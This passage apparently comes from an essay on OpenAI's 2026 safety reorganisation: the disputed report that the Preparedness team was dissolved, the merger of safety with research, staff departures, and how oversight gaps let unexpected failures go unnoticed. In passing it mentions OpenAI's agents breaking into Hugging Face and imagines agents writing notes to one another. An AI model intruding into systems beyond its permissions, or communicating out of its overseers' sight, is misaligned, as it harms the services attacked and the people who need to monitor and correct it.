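| July 2026 | It puts safety and research under one vice-president | The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, leaves |
| July 2026, according to the *Financial Times* | It dissolves the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks; OpenAI denies this | Senior staff handle the work from within other teams |

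The last row is disputed. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, repeated the newspaper's account on 17 August. The next day Constantin (2026) updated her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, with the company's response that the team remains. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts could be largely true if the specialists now work in different teams but still report to one person.

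Dissolving a team doesn't always end its work. A specialist in cyber risk may do more good among the researchers who build cyber skills into a model than in a separate office that receives the model late. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) describe the July merger of safety with research, which could have the same advantage. The merger is also close to the opposite of what the Columbia board recommended, since a single executive now has to weigh the progress of research against reasons to delay it. Both articles appeared on 11 July, coincidentally the day OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The company was thus changing who led its safety work during the weeks when somebody needed to connect the warnings of May and June.

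Haunschild and colleagues list turnover, reorganisation, new executives and investors' expectations among the reasons companies forget, and OpenAI has had all four in 2026. ETV Bharat reports that its head of ethics is among recent departures and that the company is preparing for a share sale that could value it at up to $1 trillion. In October OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has forgotten anything, and its pauses from August onwards suggest that safety had gained influence for the time being, but fewer people remain who could remember why a particular rule exists.

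Other companies besides OpenAI have done this. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November, moving most of the staff to other groups. Those teams worked mainly on present-day products, and both companies said the work would continue. OpenAI looks worst partly because journalists follow it most closely.

The three research leaders mentioned in OpenAI's denial cover the same three areas that the company's Preparedness Framework tracks. This matters for unknown failures, which may fall outside those areas. If someone finds agents writing notes to one another, for example, the finding fits none of the three areas and will reach Jain only if one of the leaders, or someone else, thinks it worth passing on.
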